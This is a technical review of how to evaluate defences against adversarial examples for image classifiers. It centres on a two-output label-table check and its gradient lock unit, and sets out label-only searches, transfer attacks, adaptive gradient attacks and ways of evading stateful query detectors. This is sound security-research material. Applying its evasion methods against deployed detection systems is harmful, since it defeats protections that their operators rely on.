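Krakover, Levi and colleagues use CLIP to measure how well a picture fits descriptions such as "An image with noise" in *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (2026). Their main results are AUCs for seven untargeted attacks on four classifiers. They also tried a simpler detector based on how far an attack moves a picture in CLIP's internal representation. Its AUC was 93.9% for FGSM but only 66.3% for Carlini-Wagner and 66.8% for DeepFool, so the ranking of attacks that Carlini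 and Wagner saw in 2017 still matters.

A test can include many attacks and still assume that the attacker does not know of the detector. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) tests 16 kinds of alteration, including blurs and rotations, and reports detection accuracy and the share of adversarial pictures caught. *A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts* (2026) uses FGSM, its iterated version, Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. These tests show whether a detector depends on the traces of one attack, but an attacker who knows of the detector can look for pictures without such traces.

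Detection rates in recent papers can also include many failed attacks. For each attack, *A Statistical Method for Attack-Agnostic Adversarial Attack Detection with Compressive Sensing Comparison* (2025) makes one altered picture from each of 10,000 test images and reports the share that its detector flags. In its CIFAR-10 experiments, the classifier still labelled 62.72% of the pictures correctly after an FGSM attack, so a detection rate over all of them would be measured mostly on failed attacks.

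Other recent work also tests detectors against attacks designed to evade them. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Using Surrogate Models* (Feldsar, Mayer and Rauber, 2023) compares a neural network's predictions with those of simpler models trained to imitate it, and tests this method against seven standard attacks and then an adaptive attacker. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) trains a detector on one attack, tests it on four others and then adds attacks that take the detector into account. The final evaluation in *GraphRectify* (2026) uses attacks designed both to change the classifier's label and to evade the detector.

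*Learning to Verify* also recommends reporting how often the attack itself succeeds, so that a weak attack does not make a detector look better than it is. Wang and colleagues could have done this for the two-output check by publishing all four counts for each attack, since they already had both labels for every picture.

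## Testing an attacker who knows of the check but not the label table

An attacker may learn from the published paper, or from a few refusals, that the system has a second output and a table of label pairs. If he doesn't know which labels the defender has paired, how well the table protects the system depends on whether he can see both labels, only the system's acceptances and refusals, or nothing.

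### Reading the table from both outputs

An attacker who can see both labels can learn the label table from ordinary photographs. If he submits a photograph of a cat and sees "cat" on the main output and "truck" on the check output, he knows that the table's entry for "cat" is "truck". One correctly classified photograph per class gives him the whole table, so ten are enough for CIFAR-10. If he only wants to force the label "cat", he needs only the cat photograph.

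The network's mistakes hardly slow the attacker down. If he sees whether the system accepts a photograph, he can use any accepted one, even if its main label is wrong, because its main and check labels must still be a pair in the table. If he can't see this, he can try several photographs of each class and take the most common check label for that class.

A service has no reason to publish its check labels, but anyone who has the weights of both outputs can compute them. The table is therefore hardly secret from an attacker with a full copy of the network.

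### Searching with acceptances and refusals alone

More often, the attacker sees the main label when the system accepts a picture and no label when it refuses. He can't recover the table from these replies, however many pictures he submits, because the names of the check labels don't affect which pictures the basic design accepts. A system that pairs "cat" with "truck" and one that pairs "cat" with "ship" can give the same reply to every picture.

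For the same reason, the attacker doesn't need the table. To get the system to accept a photograph of a dog as a cat, he can start from a photograph of a cat and change it little by little towards the dog photograph, submitting each new version. If the system still outputs "cat", he keeps the change. If it rejects the picture or gives another label, he undoes the change and tries a different one. Every picture he keeps has passed the check, so its check label must be the partner of "cat", although he never finds out what that label is.

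The Boundary Attack searches ordinary classifiers in this way. In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) ran it on a CIFAR-10 classifier that had no second output and returned only labels. They let each pixel value change by up to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. The attack always produced the chosen label, after 14,720 queries on average. A version of the NES attack, which estimates gradients from the labels of many nearby pictures, also succeeded every time but needed 325,200 queries.

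A two-output check would probably raise these numbers, because the search has to stay among the smaller set of pictures that satisfy both outputs, and it could get stuck there while the picture still looks like a cat. The search must fail if no picture close enough to the dog satisfies both outputs, but hiding the table does not make such pictures rarer.

Wang and colleagues do not report a search of this kind. Their grey-box test uses a gradient-based attack, which the gradient lock unit is meant to obstruct, but a search based on which inputs are accepted can work without gradients.

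### Guessing or rebuilding the table

An attacker with no access to the system has no replies to learn from, so to aim at a particular check label he has to guess the label table or rebuild it.

An attacker who wants one target label needs only one entry of the table. If each of ten classes can have any of the other nine as its check label, that entry has nine candidates, and a random guess is right 11% of the time. If he makes nine altered pictures, one for each candidate, one of them will be aimed at the right label. He does not need to guess the whole table, for which there are 9¹⁰ = 3,486,784,401 possibilities, or 1,334,961 if no two classes may share a check label.

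Cryptographers measure secrets in bits, where each extra bit doubles the number of possibilities. If all 3.5 billion versions of the table are equally likely, the full table is a 31.7-bit secret, but a single entry is only a 3.2-bit secret. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, a single entry would be a secret of about 10 bits, while modern encryption keys usually have at least 128.

The nine candidates are not equally likely either. The defender uses a published procedure to pair each class with the one it is least often confused with, and the attacker can repeat that procedure on a substitute model. He may not need to use the defender's attack, since Wang and colleagues made class maps from several kinds of adversarial example and found a similar pattern in all of them. They present this as a strength, because a check built with one attack should then work against others, but it also makes the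 table easier to rebuild.

The attacker's copy of the table may well contain errors, because the maps show the general pattern of confusions, while the table depends on the smallest value for each class. Several values may be close to zero, and a different network could easily put them in a different order. The two versions of the paper also give opposite formulas, so the attacker might have to try both. An imperfect copy still helps. If it gave the right entry half the time, an attacker who tried the copy's entry first and then the others in random order would need 3.25 attempts on average instead of 5.

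Wang and colleagues nevertheless call it "a very strong assumption" that the attacker has learned the pairs. That seems hard to justify when each entry has only nine candidates and anyone who sees both outputs can read it from one photograph. Their attacker also learns the pairs from adversarial examples, which is a poor choice because the defender trains the check output to break the pairing on such examples. Later in the paper, they describe an attacker who finds an approximate table just by querying the model. Their experiment makes a stronger assumption, that the attacker can compute gradients through both outputs, and anyone who can do that can also read the table.

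### Attacking through a separately trained copy

An attacker without access may not have to guess the label table. He can train his own two-output network with any one-to-one table, alter a picture until it passes his own check as a cat, and send it to the real system. His table will almost certainly differ from the defender's, but the label paired with "cat" has the same role in both networks, whichever label that is.

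The defender's table matters to this attacker only if several classes share a check label, because sharing changes which pictures the system accepts. Otherwise, the attacker's success depends on how well a picture that satisfies both outputs of one network transfers to another network trained in the same way.

Carlini and Wagner tested other detectors like this in 2017, using their limited-knowledge attacker. For the network with an extra class for adversarial examples, they split the training data in half and trained one network for the attacker and one for the defender. They then attacked the first network with full access to its weights and tried the resulting pictures on the second. They report these results for MNIST:

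| Detector | What the attacker used | Success rate | Average L₂ change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra "adversarial" class | His own network, trained on the other half of the data | 98% | 5.3, against 5.1 with no detector |
| Detector attached to the classifier's inner layers | The classifier and his own detector, trained on the other half of the data | 84%, or 98% with high-confidence examples | 28% larger for the high-confidence examples |
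| Typicality of hidden features | His own version of the statistic, from 5% of the data | "still succeeds" | Same as with full knowledge |
| Disagreement when the network randomly drops some units | His own network, trained on different data | 90%, or 98% with larger changes | 4.23 for the 98% |

The separate detector that labels pictures ordinary or adversarial did no better than the extra class. The result for the detector attached to the inner layers is a little puzzling, because Carlini and Wagner say elsewhere that its designers claimed robustness only on CIFAR-10.

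The network with the extra class is closest to the two-output design, since a single network both classifies and detects. The detector made the attack only slightly harder, raising the average change needed from 5.1 to 5.3. Not having the weights hindered the attacker much more, since an attacker with full access to the same kind of detector needed an average change of only 2.26. On CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner found that pictures had to change about four times as much to transfer, though people still could not see the changes.

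The two-output check might do better than these detectors. Chosen labels transfer less easily on larger photographs than on MNIST, and here both labels have to transfer. Wang and colleagues' experiments did not test this, because their substitutes had no check output. A defender could test it by training a second two-output network on different data with a different table, attacking both of its outputs, and counting how many of the resulting pictures the original system accepts with the chosen label.

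### Watching for suspicious sequences of queries

An attacker who searches by seeing which pictures the system accepts usually sends it hundreds or thousands of very similar ones. A defender can look for this pattern even when each picture passes the check.

Chen and colleagues built a detector that keeps a history of each user's queries. A neural network converts every picture into 256 numbers, so that pictures that look alike get similar numbers. For each new picture, the detector computes the average distance to the 50 most similar pictures in the user's history. If this average falls below a threshold, the detector raises an alarm, and the service cancels the account and clears the history. They set the threshold so that a user who submitted the CIFAR-10 training pictures in random order would raise an alarm on 0.1% of them.

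In their tests, the Boundary Attack set off 288 alarms on average before it succeeded, and NES set off 6,377. Because the detector needs 50 earlier pictures for comparison, it can raise at most one alarm per 51 queries. Both attacks came very close to that maximum. An attacker would need a new account after each alarm, so a single adversarial example would take hundreds or thousands of accounts.

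Chen and colleagues also tried to evade their own detector with what they call query blinding. They altered every query, for example by changing its brightness, so that successive queries looked less alike but mostly kept their labels. The most successful version used a neural network trained to make the alterations. With it, NES succeeded in 76% of attempts and set off 97 alarms on average, compared with 12 for a simpler detector that measured distances between the raw pixels.

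The cancellations give the attacker some information about the detector. Chen and colleagues calculate that he could learn about 5.6 bits from each account, using about 68 queries. They expect he would need thousands of accounts to learn anything useful.

#### Later evaluations

The later paper *Blacklight* (2020) points out that the detector flags only a small share of an attack's queries, because it clears the history after each alarm, and that a persistent attacker can continue with other accounts. Its own detector, also called Blacklight, converts segments of each picture into short codes. It refuses a picture if the codes are too similar to those of an earlier picture from any user, so opening new accounts doesn't help the attacker.

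Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, confirmed that Blacklight stopped all six standard attacks they tried. Their modified attacker first uses refusals to learn how different two queries must be to avoid refusal, then spaces out the remaining queries accordingly. With this change, at least one attack reached a success rate of 99% or more against Blacklight and two similar detectors on every dataset they tried.

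Of the six, QEBA's results are the most relevant here, because the attack uses only the classifier's output labels and tries to produce a chosen one. Against Blacklight, its success rate rose from 0% to 98% on CIFAR-10, with an average of 1,294 queries per success. On ImageNet it reached only 50%, with about 38,000 queries. Feng and colleagues estimate that the additional queries would cost $1 to $18 on commercial services.

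They also attacked the 2019 detector, and needed only 2 to 21 accounts for success rates of 98% to 100%. The attacker still lost about one account per 51 queries, but the newer attacks needed far fewer queries, from 67 to 1,063 on average. The attack with the fewest queries used the classifier's probabilities and counted any wrong label as a success, so its figures are too favourable for an attacker who sees only labels and wants a particular one. Even so, a defence that penalises attackers per query gets weaker as attacks need fewer queries.

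Comparing individual queries has other drawbacks. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) notes that ordinary users sometimes send similar pictures, and that an attacker can adjust his steps to stay just outside the threshold. A stricter threshold would catch more attackers but also more ordinary users. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) studies this trade-off mathematically. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) describes a label-only attack with random variations that Blacklight never detected on ImageNet, although Blacklight detected competing attacks in at least 95% of cases.

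*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) uses a second test to reduce false alarms. The detector first looks for groups of similar pictures, using secret random numbers to make the comparison harder to predict. It then checks how the classifier's probability for one label changes from picture to picture. In an attack, this probability tends to drift because each query depends on earlier replies. Stills from a surveillance camera may look just as similar without this drift.

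They tested the detector on streams that mixed attacks with ordinary pictures and camera stills:

| Detector | CIFAR-10: attack queries caught | CIFAR-10: false alarms | ImageNet: attack queries caught | ImageNet: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blacklight, default settings | 97% | 31% | 91% | 42% |
| Blacklight, tuned | 67% | 0% | 54% | 0% |
| Lee and colleagues | 100% | 0% | 100% | 6% |

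Lee and colleagues define both rates in this test as shares of the flagged queries. Rates defined that way would add up to 100%, but these do not, so they were probably calculated using the usual definitions. Lee and colleagues also report that their detector withstands the adaptive attack of Feng and colleagues, but the 2019 detector and Blacklight also did well in their designers' own tests.

#### Attacks that leave no suspicious sequence

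None of these detectors would notice an attacker who reads the label table from both outputs, because he sends only ten or so unrelated photographs, as any customer might. They would also miss an attacker who prepares his picture on a substitute and submits it once. But if he builds the substitute by querying the real system, the detectors may notice him, because the method of Papernot and colleagues makes each new picture by slightly changing an earlier one. According to *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, researchers have proposed similar detectors for this kind of copying.

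Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their detector cannot detect attacks prepared offline, and suggest combining it with ensemble adversarial training, in which the defender trains the classifier on adversarial examples made on several other networks. On CIFAR-10, this reduced the success rate of Carlini-Wagner examples made on a substitute from 18.8% to 1.0% for targeted attacks and from 59.1% to 16.4% for untargeted ones. It also raised the classifier's error rate on ordinary pictures from 7.8% to 14.6%.

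## Testing a fully informed attacker

An attacker who has the network's weights can also read the label table, so he can search for a picture that gets both labels right.

### Aiming at both labels

Instead of L₁(Z(x), t) alone, a fully informed attacker minimises the two-part loss

η₁ L₁(Z(x), t) + η₂ L₂(Z′(x), m(t)),

where η₁ and η₂ set how much each label counts. Both terms depend on the same pixels, so he adds their gradients in the same proportions and otherwise searches as before.

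In the earlier example of a dog altered to pass as a cat, the main label was already "cat", but the check output gave "ship" a score of 3.8 and the required "truck" only 3.1. With Carlini-Wagner losses and κ = 0, L₁ is already zero, so an unaware attacker only has to make the change smaller. L₂ is 3.8 − 3.1 = 0.7, so the informed attacker continues until the score for "truck" reaches the score for "ship".

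Wang and colleagues concede in the 2018 version of their paper that this attack works. They write that a simple weighted sum of the two losses is enough to find adversarial examples, and that the check "collapses in this case". They give no figures, but they could hardly claim otherwise, because nothing in the basic design makes the check label harder to reach by gradient than the main label. Against a fully informed attacker, the defence therefore depends on one further component, the gradient lock unit.

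### The gradient lock unit

The gradient lock unit, g, passes the check logits through two fully connected layers and multiplies the main logits by the result, class by class:

Z*_i(x) = Z_i(x) × g_i(Z′(x)).

The system takes its main label from Z* and its check label from Z′. Wang and colleagues write that the added fully connected layers have no parameters to train. Such layers normally do, so anyone rebuilding the network would have to guess what this means.

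The attacker now has to use Z* in place of Z in his loss. By the product rule, the gradient of each multiplied logit is

∇Z*_i = g_i ∇Z_i + Z_i ∇g_i.

The two aims therefore interact. When the attacker changes pixels to push the check label towards "truck", he also rescales every main logit.

Wang and colleagues argue that this should stop a gradient search because the lock lengthens the path along which the attacker computes gradients, so that the gradients vanish. They also argue that each step uses the values of Z and Z′ from the step before, so that changes to one output undo progress on the other.

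The argument about outdated values applies to every gradient search, and small steps solve the problem. Suppose Z_cat = 4 and g_cat = 0.5, so that Z*_cat = 2. A step raises Z_cat by 0.1 and lowers g_cat by 0.02. The product rule predicts a change of 0.5 × 0.1 − 4 × 0.02 = −0.03, and the true change is 4.1 × 0.48 − 2 = −0.032, so the error is only 0.002. With a step one tenth as long, the predicted change is a tenth as large but the error is a hundredth as large. The attacker can also see from the gradient that this step would lower the "cat" logit, so he would choose a different step.

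The argument about vanishing gradients is not much stronger. The lock adds two layers to one route through a network that already has six convolutional layers. The route through Z gains only a multiplication, and the L₂ term does not go through the lock. If g made all the multiplied logits very small, their gradients would be small too, but the attacker could multiply that part of the loss by a large constant.

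### The test on MNIST

Wang and colleagues ran the Carlini-Wagner attack with the two-part loss on 100 MNIST images at each value of κ. For the targeted attacks they picked the target label at random. They counted an attempt as a failure if the search found no solution or produced an entirely black or white image. These are the success rates:

| Attack | κ = 0 | κ = 5 to 20 | κ = 25 | κ = 30 | κ = 35 | κ = 40 |
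|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, undefended network | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Untargeted, defended network | 8% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Targeted, undefended network | 100% | 100% | 98% | 96% | 92% | 90% |
| Targeted, defended network | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

If none of 100 attempts succeed, the true success rate could be as high as about 3% at 95% confidence, because 0.97¹⁰⁰ is about 0.05. Pooling all 900 targeted attempts would lower this limit to about 0.3%, but only if the attempts were independent, and Wang and colleagues may have used the same 100 images at every κ. Eight successes in 100 are compatible with a true rate between about 3.5% and 15%. These limits apply only to this attack on MNIST. A different attack could do much better, and there is no corresponding test on CIFAR-10.

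The column for κ = 0 matters most, because this attacker does not need his pictures to transfer. The same κ also sets a different threshold on the defended network, because the lock changes the scale of the logits. If g multiplied them by 0.1, a lead of 5 on Z* would require a lead of about 50 on Z.

The table also does not show how much the lock contributes, because it compares a network with no defence to one that has adversarial training, the check and the lock. Measuring the lock's contribution would require running the same attack on a two-output network without the lock. Wang and colleagues expect that attack to succeed but do not report having tried it.

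### Why the attack should have succeeded every time

The Carlini-Wagner attack searches for the smallest change that works, but sets no upper limit on its size. If necessary, it could turn a picture of a 3 into an ordinary picture of a 7. The system accepts all but 0.09% of ordinary MNIST digits and labels 99.4% of those correctly, so for every starting digit and every target, there is some picture that the system would accept and label as the target. With κ = 0, a search that worked properly would always find one.

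Carlini and colleagues say that any attack with no limit on how much it can change the image should reach 100% success, and that if it doesn't, the evaluator is applying it incorrectly. They also say that the median L₂ distance between an MNIST digit and the most similar image with a different label is less than 9. A working untargeted attack should need a median change of no more than about 9, whatever the defence, because the attacker could always substitute that other image.

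The 0% and 8% therefore measure a search that broke down, and do not show whether a small change could satisfy both outputs, which is what a defender needs to know. For attacks that do not limit the size of the change, Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting its average or median size instead of the success rate. Wang and colleagues do not report this, nor do they use the alternative of setting a limit and counting any larger change as a failure.

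The black and white images are a clue to what went wrong. To keep pixel values between 0 and 1, the Carlini-Wagner attack writes each pixel as ½(tanh ω + 1) and searches over ω. As ω grows, the pixel approaches 1 and its gradient shrinks towards zero; at ω = 5, it is about 1/5,500 of its value for a mid-grey pixel. If the lock made some gradients very large, a few steps could drive the pixels to the ends of their range, where the search would get stuck. This is a guess, but it would be easy to check by recording the loss at each step.

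### Signs of gradient masking

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, list five warning signs that a defence merely spoils the gradients:

- Single-step attacks do better than iterated ones.
- Attackers without the network's gradients do better than attackers with them.
- An attack with no limit on the change does not reach 100% success.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that a gradient search missed.
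- Allowing a larger change does not raise the success rate.

The failure to reach 100% is plain in the MNIST test. Other results in the 2018 version suggest that single-step attacks and attackers without gradients may also do too well. This table gives the share of altered pictures that the defended network's main output still labelled correctly after an untargeted attack:

| Attack | MNIST, with weights | MNIST, substitute only | CIFAR-10, with weights | CIFAR-10, substitute only |
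|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 99.0% | 96.2% | 73.0% | 68.6% |
| Iterated gradient sign | 98.9% | 95.8% | 84.6% | 62.5% |
| DeepFool | 98.5% | 96.3% | 84.8% | 71.3% |

The attacker with only a substitute did more damage than the attacker with the weights in all six comparisons, and on CIFAR-10 a single FGSM step with the weights did more damage than the iterated attack. Neither should happen when the attacks work properly. The comparison is not entirely fair, because Wang and colleagues chose a fairly large ε for FGSM so that it would transfer, and the figures near 85% look doubtful for other reasons. But DeepFool does not limit how much it changes a picture, and with the weights it reduced the undefended MNIST network's accuracy to 0%. It should have come close to that on the defended network too, unless Wang and colleagues made the adversarial pictures on an undefended one.

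The informed attacker may have done worse than the unaware one. The informed attacker's best result was 8%, while the unaware attacker's undetected success rate on MNIST, estimated earlier, could have been as high as 20%. An informed attack that works properly should do at least as well as an unaware one.

#### Attacks that use the Jacobian

Wang and colleagues themselves attribute the lock's effect to vanishing gradients. They add that attacks such as JSMA "can still effectively find adversarial examples", because the defence essentially targets gradient-based searches. In their introduction, they criticise earlier gradient-masking defences for the same weakness.

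This admission is more damaging than it looks. JSMA chooses which pixels to alter by using the Jacobian, a table of how fast each output changes with each pixel. The gradient of any loss on those outputs is a weighted sum of the rows of that table:

∇L = Σ_i (∂L/∂o_i) ∇o_i,

where o_i stands for the outputs. If the rows contain enough information for JSMA to succeed, the lock has not destroyed it. The two-part loss must be combining the rows badly, and the attacker is free to write another loss. The 2018 version gives no figures for an informed attacker using JSMA, however, so its success there is an expectation rather than a result.

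#### The defences of 2018

Defences of this kind had a poor record at the time. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018 whose designers claimed they could withstand an attacker with full knowledge. They found that seven relied on what they called obfuscated gradients, meaning gradient masking that follows from a defence's design. They defeated six of these completely and one partly, without changing images more than each defence's designers had allowed. Accuracy fell to 5% with one of the seven, a method for detecting adversarial examples.

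The two exceptions both used adversarial training. The better known one kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when the attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.031. This is far from a solution, but Athalye and colleagues found no reason to doubt the figure, and gradient attacks on that network behaved as expected.

### Informed attacks on other detectors

Carlini and Wagner had attacked ten detectors with full knowledge the year before. Their attacks on two of them are the natural comparison for the two-output check, because those detectors are also trained neural networks:

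| MNIST network | Success rate | Average L₂ change |
|---|---|---|
| No detector | 100% | 2.05 |
| Extra class for adversarial examples | 100% | 2.26 |
| Separate detector network | 100% | 2.31 |

The detectors increased the necessary change by only 10% to 13%. On CIFAR-10 the increase was less than 5%.

To attack the separate detector, Carlini and Wagner combined the two networks into a single classifier with one additional class. They set the logit of this class to

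(Z_D(x) + 1) × the largest logit of the main classifier,

where Z_D is positive when the detector flags the picture. The additional class then wins exactly when the detector raises an alarm, so an ordinary targeted attack on the combined classifier has to fool both networks. The formula multiplies one network's output by the other's, much as the gradient lock unit does, and the search still succeeded every time. Carlini and Wagner did choose the formula to keep the loss on a steady scale, which the designers of a defence have no reason to do. But it shows that multiplying two outputs is not in itself an obstacle to gradient descent.

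Carlini and Wagner's attack on the detector that randomly drops some of the network's units shows that a failed search can make a detector look stronger than it is. They first tried the same kind of combined classifier, and the detector still caught 60% of the pictures. This happened because they had computed the disagreement between predictions from probabilities, which differ by orders of magnitude, so no single constant could balance the loss against the size of the change. They then fixed several random choices of dropped units, averaged the ordinary Carlini-Wagner loss over the resulting networks, and succeeded 98% of the time.

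Detectors can still force an informed attacker to make larger changes to an image. The average change on MNIST rose to 3.68 for the detector that drops units and to 3.81 for one that measures how typical the hidden features are. Changes of that size start to be visible to people. A comparable figure for the two-output network would be much more useful than a success rate of 0%.

### Adaptive evaluations since 2018

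An attacker designs an adaptive attack for a particular defence. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, report that almost no papers on defences included tests with such attacks in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. They studied thirteen recent defences, almost all of which had been tested with adaptive attacks, and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one. They used only well-known techniques, so they blame the weakness of the earlier tests on how researchers ran them rather than on a lack of tools.

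One of the thirteen, k-Winners Take All, has a similar purpose to the gradient lock unit. It keeps only the k largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero, so that small changes to the image make the predictions jump and the gradients become useless. Tramèr and colleagues defeated it partly by changing the search method. They sometimes do better with an attack that uses only the network's outputs than with one that follows its gradients.

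They also recommend that a loss be consistent, meaning that a better value always indicates a better attack. The two-part loss may be inconsistent when κ is above zero. Suppose both terms are Carlini-Wagner losses with κ = 20 and equal weights. One picture scores −20 on the main output and +1 on the check output, for a total of −19, and the system refuses it. Another scores −5 on both, for a total of −10, and the system accepts it. The attack would select the first picture, because high confidence on one output outweighs failure on the other. The attacker could avoid this by minimising the larger of the two losses instead of their sum, since the larger one is negative only when both labels are right. This problem does not occur when κ = 0, because neither term can fall below zero.

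Some of the thirteen defences also used adversarial training. Many of these were less robust than adversarial training alone, because the attack used for training was too weak to find adversarial examples reliably. Wang and colleagues, for example, trained their network on examples generated with FGSM, one of the weakest attacks.

Newer evaluations follow this advice more closely, though not perfectly. Räber and colleagues wrote four adaptive attacks against defences that compress a picture before classifying it. One ignores the compression when computing gradients, and another uses the gradients of a separate network trained to imitate the compressor. A third is designed to make the compressor distort the picture as much as possible, and the last uses gradients from the same compressor set to produce less or more realistic pictures. With changes of up to 8/255 per pixel, the best attack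 reduced a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet to 0.24% when the defence was JPEG compression. When the defence was a learned compressor called CRDR, accuracy was 8.6% in its less realistic setting and 21.2% in its more realistic one.

Räber and colleagues conclude that realistic reconstructions offer some protection and that gradient masking does not explain it. Their attacks take only 10 steps by default, but Carlini and colleagues expect attacks of this size to need up to 100 or even 1,000 steps to converge. Accuracy might well fall further with more steps.

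Some researchers also still make the old mistakes. Räber and colleagues describe a defence that removed adversarial changes with a diffusion model, a network that learns to turn noise into pictures. Other researchers defeated it and proposed an improved version, but tested that version only with the attack that had defeated the original.

### Tests that would settle the matter

The best test of the gradient lock unit would probably be an attack that avoids it, such as the one described earlier that imitates the hidden features of a genuine picture. That attack's gradient starts at the last hidden layer, so it never passes through the lock. Tramèr and colleagues found this kind of attack effective against many detectors.

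An attacker can also keep the two-part loss and simplify the gradient. Athalye and colleagues do this with Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation, which runs the full defence to get its outputs but replaces the troublesome component with a simpler one when computing the gradient. Here, the attacker could hold g fixed during each step and update it before the next. The gradient of Z*_i would then be g_i ∇Z_i. It would be slightly wrong, so the search might take more steps, but Athalye and colleagues found that such gradients usually suffice.

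A defender cannot stop an attacker from changing his own copy of the network. Wang and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the network and the defence but cannot change either. This is reasonable for the network that the defender runs, but not for the attacker's copy. They accept such a change for defensive distillation, where they describe an attacker putting a temperature back into the softmax.

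Several other tests follow from the recommendations of Carlini and colleagues:

| Test | Result that would count against the lock |
|---|---|
| Run the search described earlier that uses only the system's labels and refusals | The attack finds matching pictures with small changes |
| Attack a similar network without the lock and send the pictures to the defended one | The pictures pass more often than those made with the defended network's own gradients |
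| Double the number of steps, and try at least ten random starting points | The success rate goes up |
| Try several ratios of η₁ to η₂ | The success rate depends strongly on the ratio |
| Try 100,000 random changes within the limit | Any of them passes where the gradient search failed |

The evaluator should count a picture as vulnerable if any of the attacks succeeds on it. If three attacks each succeed on 30% of the pictures, the share of vulnerable pictures could be anywhere from 30% to 90%, depending on how much the successes overlap. Reporting only the best attack's success rate could then leave out as many as two-thirds of the vulnerable pictures.

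If every one of these attacks needed a much larger change with the lock than without it, on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, that would be fairly good evidence that the lock does more than hinder one optimiser. It would not prove that no small matching change exists, because an attacker needs only one working method, and it might be one that was not tested. A proof would have to show, for a given picture and limit ε, that no allowed input satisfies both outputs. Carlini and colleagues point out that such proofs cover only the pictures examined and often take too much computation even for networks of modest size.

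## Replacing the label table with a secret key

An attacker who has the weights of the two-output network can also read its label table. A defender who wants a secret to stay hidden even if the weights are stolen has to store it separately. Cryptographers use a key, a random number that the user can choose freely. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, the rest of the design can be public.

An attacker can prepare for a defence that has no key once its design is published. *ML-Assisted Power Side-Channel Attacks on ML Accelerators in Shared FPGAs* (2026) studies attackers who spy on a neural network by measuring the power use of a chip they share with it. It tests a defence that distorts the attacker's data by a fixed public rule. When the attacker applied the same rule to his own training data, the accuracy of one of his models rose from 45.5% to 56.5%. The paper calls such a rule obfuscation and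 predicts that a secret distortion, newly drawn for each use, would protect better.

### What makes a good secret

Carlini and colleagues set two conditions for a secret. The defender must be able to generate a new one efficiently if the old one leaks, and an attacker must not be able to learn anything about it by querying the system. In their example, a defender adds a fixed random vector to the network's output, and the attacker recovers the vector by subtracting the output he expected from the one he sees.

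The label table does badly on the first condition because renaming the check labels does not change which pictures pass. To change that, the defender has to retrain the network, and even then a picture that satisfied both of the old outputs may also satisfy the new ones.

A one-to-one table fails the second condition if the attacker sees check labels, but meets it perfectly if he sees only acceptances and refusals. Even then the table does not protect the system, because he can search for accepted pictures without knowing it. The two conditions are therefore not enough, and the attack must also depend on the secret.

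A longer key does not solve this problem. Suppose a defender shuffles the 784 pixels of every MNIST digit into the same secret order and passes them to a fully connected network, in which each first-layer unit takes a weighted sum of all the pixels. There are 784! possible orders, so the key has about 6,400 bits. But training on shuffled pixels produces the same kind of network as training on unshuffled ones, with the first-layer weights in a different order, so a network the attacker trains without shuffling is as good a substitute as one trained with the right key.

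### Pseudorandom classifiers

*Toward Universal Detection of Adversarial Examples via Pseudorandom Classifiers* (Zhu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) combines a random labelling of the classes with a keyed transformation of the picture. The detector learns from ordinary pictures only, so it does not depend on guessing which attack will be used.

#### Labels of several bits

With ten classes, each class has its own string of five bits, exactly two of them ones. For example, "cat" might be 11000, "dog" 01010 and "truck" 00101. The network returns five numbers between 0 and 1, which the system rounds to bits. Training treats each bit as a separate yes-or-no question. The first bit, for instance, separates the four classes whose strings begin with 1 from the other six.

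An altered picture of a dog passes as a cat only if its first bit changes to 1 and its fourth to 0. If only the first bit changes, the output is 11010, which belongs to no class, so the system rejects the picture. Zhu and colleagues expect many attacks to fail this way because an adversarial picture tends to have features of both its original class and its target class.

Ten of the 32 possible strings are valid, so a random string would pass 31.25% of the time. A random pair of labels would pass the two-output check only 10% of the time, so a single classifier of this kind is the weaker check. Exactly ten strings have two ones, so an attacker who knows the design knows which strings are valid and lacks only their assignment to classes.

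The rounding makes the check somewhat stricter. Numbers above 0.9 become 1, those below 0.1 become 0, and anything in between becomes 0.5. The system then adds up the differences between the result and each valid string over all the bits, and refuses the picture if the smallest total exceeds a threshold τ. For ten classes τ is 0, so one bit rounded to 0.5 is enough for a refusal.

On CIFAR-100, the threshold τ seems too loose to catch the mixtures of labels that the design should catch. Each label is a 50-bit string with two ones, and τ is 3. Two labels differ in at most four bits, so any mixture of the two is within a distance of 2 of one of them and passes. A random 50-bit string would almost never pass.

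#### A key for the pixels

Multi-bit labels alone would not stop an attacker who has the weights, since he could aim at all five bits of his target. The system therefore scrambles the picture first. For each pixel value v, it computes

φ(v) = SHA-256(key followed by v).

SHA-256 is a standard hash function. Its output looks random but is always the same for the same input. Each hash is 32 bytes long, so with one hash per pixel, a 28 by 28 pixel MNIST digit becomes an array of 28 by 28 by 32 numbers. The 128-bit key is far too long to guess.

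The attacker can compute gradients with respect to the scrambled numbers, but he cannot work out from them how to change the pixels. Brightness levels 100 and 101 look almost the same to a person but have unrelated codes.

This also makes the network's ordinary task harder. Zhu and colleagues' network was at first much less accurate than a conventional classifier. They narrowed the gap by varying the training pictures and adding a little noise to the scrambled numbers, but did not close it.

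#### What an ensemble adds

To catch more attacks, the defender trains K classifiers, each with its own key and its own assignment of strings. If member i refuses an altered picture with probability p_i, and the members respond independently, the chance that at least one refuses it is

1 − ∏(1 − p_i).

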